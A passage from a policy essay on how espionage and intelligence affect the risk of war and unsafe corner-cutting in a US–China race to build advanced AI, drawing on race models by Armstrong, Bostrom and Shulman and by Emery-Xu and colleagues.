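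The first part of the reply is fair, since governments might consider sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed it. But Arnold's criticism still applies to the proposal, because a government that had publicly promised to sabotage a dangerous project would be under more pressure to act on a doubtful report.

Inspections would help, but they are difficult to get. The proposal's backers hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

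Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about checking an agreement. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. That seems doubtful while companies sell their leading models to the public. A model that is good at programming can help a bank update its software and also help an AI laboratory build its next model.

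### Would promises not to attack work better?

Much of the intelligence that could reassure a government would also help it plan an attack. The location of a data centre could help inspectors check an agreement or help an air force choose a target. Details of its power supply could show how heavily it was being used or how to shut it down. A hacker who could watch a training run from inside the network might also be able to corrupt it.

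The state under observation can't easily tell which use its rival intends. The sabotage proposal makes this worse because it would have each side keep its AI projects exposed to attack. One of its suggestions is to build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer civilians.

Mazarr would try to make attacks less attractive instead. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, collect as much intelligence as it could, and protect itself against attacks and accidents. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that threats of sabotage could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons.

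A promise not to attack is easy to break, but it is more believable if an attack would achieve little. If a state has backup sites and can repair damage quickly, its rivals gain less from striking first, so it can let them see more of its AI programme with less risk.

But Mazarr also proposes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which conflicts with his call for better intelligence. If both sides hid their data centres, each would know less about the other and might fear it more. In 1972 the superpowers dealt with a similar conflict by agreeing not to hide what each needed to see by satellite. An AI agreement might likewise let governments protect data centres but not conceal them, although seeing the buildings would still reveal little about the models inside.

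### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Besides the danger of an attack, two governments racing to build advanced AI might cut corners on safety and cause a disaster that harms them both. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to examine how information affects this risk.

Each team in the race has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner builds a working AI with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

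A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

With two teams, the model gives these levels of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

| What the teams know | Safety level | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | µ/(2e) | Neither can tell whether cutting corners would help |
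| Only their own capability | c/(1 + e) | A weak team takes more risks to make up for its weakness |
| Both capabilities | Lead/e, for the leader | A leader with a small lead can't afford many precautions |

The last case is easiest to follow when e = 1. A leader that is 0.9 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.9 and still match a rival that takes no precautions. The chance of a disaster is then 10%. If its lead is only 0.2, it must lower its safety level to 0.2 to match that rival, and the chance of a disaster rises to 80%.

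Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only itself | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

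Good spies can make things worse because they change the main danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the main danger is a weak winner, which requires both teams to be weak. If each also knows the other's capability, the main danger is a close race, and when µ is high, two teams are more likely to be close than to both be weak.

*Racing to the Precipice* says in its summary that danger rises as teams learn more about each other, but its results show that this depends on how hostile the teams are (e) and how much capability matters (µ). When µ is 1 and e is 0.5, knowing everything about each other reduces the risk from 56% to 42%.

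The model suggests another reason to worry about transferring espionage. If theft cut the leader's advantage from 0.9 to 0.5, and both sides knew it, the chance of a disaster at e = 1 would rise from 10% to 50%. The thief would be closer to winning but would share in any disaster.

### When does that danger arise?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their model has two states, and each state's performance, k, is again its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability:

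1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. If state 1 leads by 0.2, its chance of winning is 55% when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners is more likely to change who wins. They compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which each also knows its rival's, which they say could happen if espionage made secrets impossible to keep. In their main simulation, which assumes high enmity, knowing the rival's capability makes the race riskier only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6.

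States that learn one of them is far ahead compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners. When luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so the calming effect of knowing about a rival is stronger. In such a race, states that know only how advanced their own programmes are can be more dangerous, because a weak one may still take risks in the hope of catching up.

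Early research tends to be less decisive because nobody yet knows which approach will work. If so, spying is most likely to calm a race at the beginning and to make it dangerous near the end, when governments would be most desperate for information.

The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American missile build-up of the late 1950s to Washington's false belief that it was behind. But the build-up continued after satellites had shown Washington that it was ahead, whereas the model predicts that a large, known lead would calm the race. Missile counts also don't show how much either side neglected safety.

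Spying may not calm a state that discovers it is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind made development less safe, though a laboratory game is only weak evidence about governments. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier model by Stafford and others, a larger gap lowers the risk between states with low enmity but raises it between bitter enemies.

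The model takes the level of information as given, so its states can't choose whether to spy. It also assumes at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one too, both states spend less on safety, because each benefits less from its own precautions.

### What changes if a state can attack as well as race?

Neither of these models includes the option of attacking a rival. An original example with invented numbers shows why this matters. As before, the state that is behind gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if the leader does, and 0 if there is a disaster. But it can also attack the leader's data centres, which would be worth 0.3 to it after subtracting its losses from the fighting.

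If a state's spies report that it is level with its rival, it has a 50% chance of winning the race, but both states cut corners and the winner avoids a disaster only 60% of the time. If they report that it is far behind, its chance of winning is 5%, and neither state cuts corners.

| What the spies report | Value of racing if e = 0.9 | Best choice | Value of racing if e = 0.5 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
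| The states are level | 0.33 | Race | 0.45 | Race |
| The leader is far ahead | 0.15 | Attack | 0.53 | Race |

In the race models, a state that learned it was far behind would often compete less, and both sides would be safer. In this model, a very hostile state attacks instead, because it has little hope of winning and expects to suffer if the leader wins. A state that is less hostile, or has less to fear from the leader, would rather lose the race than fight.

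A close race is therefore more likely to produce an accident, while a lopsided one is more likely to produce an attack. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might not attack if it believes it can still win, doesn't understand what is at stake, or doesn't know about the project. Good spies would tell the rival about both the project and the stakes, and if they reported a large gap, they might also convince it that it could no longer win.

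Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about Russia, which has a weak AI industry. They think such a country might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If they are right, a country that leads in AI has another reason to tolerate some theft.

How close a rival is to a breakthrough may matter more than whether it has a programme. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled a strong state that gets unreliable reports about a rival's weapons programme. As Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the model, the estimated time until the programme succeeds predicts preventive war better than the fact that the rival is arming. For advanced AI, even the developers may have little idea how long success will take.

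### When would the information be reassuring?

News that a rival is far behind should reassure the state in the lead. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". But the rival could be frightened to learn that it is far behind. To reassure it, the leader has to show restraint, for instance by limiting what it builds or sharing some of the benefits. Such restraint would lower e in the example above.

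*The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the lagging state gives up a dangerous technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. The states keep this deal only while it suits them, so each would want to check on the other. Spies could help with that, as they have with arms-control treaties.

The evidence also has to be believable. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is close to a breakthrough, and then its spies report slow progress. If they would send that report 90% of the time when progress was slow and 20% of the time when a breakthrough was close, the chance that a breakthrough is close falls to about 9%. But if the rival could plant false documents, so that the spies would report slow progress 80% of the time even when a breakthrough was close, the chance would fall only to about 28%, still above the 25% at which the government in the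 earlier weapons example would attack.

Tests that both governments agreed on and could watch would be harder to fake than stolen documents. But the tests would still have to measure the right thing, and METR couldn't do that reliably for GPT-5.6 Sol even with OpenAI's help.

Finally, a government needs time to check what its spies tell it. Suppose a rival would need a year to get from fully automated research to superintelligence. If spies took three months to notice, analysts two months to confirm it and saboteurs one month to prepare, the government could spend the other six months negotiating. If the rival needed only three weeks, the government would have to decide whether to act before the automated research began, when its spies could report only that the rival might be getting close to that point.
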